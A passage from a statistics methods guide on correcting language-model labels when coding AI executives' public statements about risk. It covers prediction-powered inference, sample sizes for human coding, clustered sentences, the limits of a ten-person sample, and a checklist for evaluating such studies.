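The second term applies only to statements that people coded. Suppose a model labels 240 of 1,000 statements as warnings, and people check 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random. They find eight false alarms and four missed warnings. Each checked statement represents ten, so the corrected total is 240 − 80 + 40 = 200, or 20%. In the full method, a second statistical model predicts the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text.

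Researchers can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to compare executives while adjusting for venue and year. They may also sample some kinds of statement more often for human coding, which helps when denials are rare. If people code half of the statements that the model labels as denials and 5% of the rest, each coded statement counts as 2 in the first group and 20 in the second. The method requires every statement to have a known chance of selection above zero, so researchers cannot simply pick statements that look interesting.

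Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, on misinformation, the language model's labels were 78% accurate, and the uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate was almost unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. In a separate simulation, 95% intervals based on uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

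### How many statements people need to code

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This result does not hold in general. In the example, the model labels 30% of cases positive and its false alarm rate is also 30%, so the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. The example also assumes equal numbers of positive and negative cases among the human labels, but people would have to read about 1,000 statements from Ellis to find 100 warnings.

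The example of Dana and Ellis is a better guide. Suppose people code 200 statements from each, and the model codes those and another 1,000 from each, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true difference is 10 points. If the statements are independent, the methods give these margins of error:

| Method | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|
| Human codes only | ±6.9 points |
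| Sensitivity and specificity formula, separately for each speaker | ±10.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±5.7 points |

Two of the corrections are less precise than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the bracketed adjustment in prediction-powered inference by a weight, which is close to zero when the model is poor and larger when it is good. In the example, the best weights are about 0.5 for Dana and 0.4 for Ellis. With these weights, the model's labels provide a useful but modest gain in precision, equivalent to having people code roughly 95 more statements from each speaker.

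Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their tests, 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% for an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. Correcting the mixture with design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, but it missed far more real differences than leaving the mixture uncorrected. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, at about 20%. More human coding is therefore usually more useful than a more elaborate correction.

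In the sampling plan, only the salience figures rely on a model's labels and so need correcting. They use about 1,130 sentences per executive. A small team could code 200 of each executive's sentences by hand, or 2,000 in all. Halving the margins of error would take about four times as much coding.

None of these methods can correct mistakes in the human codes. If the coders all read Musk as more alarmed than his words justify, the corrected score will contain the same error. Correction also can't help if the prompt measures the wrong thing. If Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had corrected their model's labels against human coders who used the same prompt, they would only have gotten a better measure of how much the texts discussed safety.

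### Why ten people are still ten people

For questions about particular executives, such as whether Amodei warned more often than Altman between 2023 and 2026, coding more documents can reduce the uncertainty. The margins in the table above are too narrow for real data because their calculation assumes that sentences are independent. Egami and colleagues' standard formulas also assume that documents are independent. As with the log ratio, the remedy is to resample whole documents, here together with their human and model labels.

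A claim about executives in general, such as that founders of AI companies sound more worried than hired managers, is limited by the number of people studied. Suppose a study has 11,300 sentences from ten people. If any two sentences by the same person are as similar as the sampling plan assumed for sentences in one document (ρ = 0.1), they provide as much information about executives in general as 99 independent sentences would. A million sentences from the same ten people would raise that figure only to 100.

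Suppose a study covers ten executives, five founders and five managers, and the share of warnings varies within each group with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 15 points, even if every label is correct. One unusual person, such as Musk, could create or hide the whole difference. A study of ten executives should therefore describe those ten and treat any pattern among them as a hypothesis to test on other people.

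### A checklist for judging a finished study

A study that fails on the first two questions below needs new data or new coding. A new analysis can fix most of the other problems if the researcher has published the statements and labels.

| Question | What a good study provides |
|---|---|
| Where did the statements come from? | A list of appearances compiled without searching for words about risk, with the number of documents from each executive, venue and year |
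| Does the name of the score match the question that coders answered? | The full codebook and prompt, with separate results for salience and concern |
| What shows that the score is valid? | Evidence from blinded readers, edited statements or another outside check, beyond agreement between repeated runs |
| Did people agree on the labels? | Alpha for each field, with its interval, from codes that people assigned separately |
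| Could the researcher have picked a convenient result? | A plan written before coding, and results from every model and prompt tried |
| Does the model make more mistakes with some speakers? | Sensitivity and specificity for each executive, with the number of human-coded statements behind them |
| Could own-developer bias explain the result? | Scores from people or from models whose developers employ none of the executives compared |
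| How did the study allow for coding errors? | The name of the correction method, and a reference set drawn at random with known probabilities |
| What do the intervals include? | Intervals for differences between executives that allow for similar sentences within documents and for the limited human sample |
| Do reasonable changes to the rules reverse the result? | Results with and without "unspecified" warnings, borrowed endorsements and disputed statements |
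| Whom do the conclusions cover? | Claims about the executives in the sample, not about technology leaders in general |
| Do the conclusions stay with what executives said? | Wording such as "expressed more concern", with no claim that someone is more worried or insincere |
| Can someone else repeat the analysis? | Statements or links to them, every human and model label, the model version and the code |
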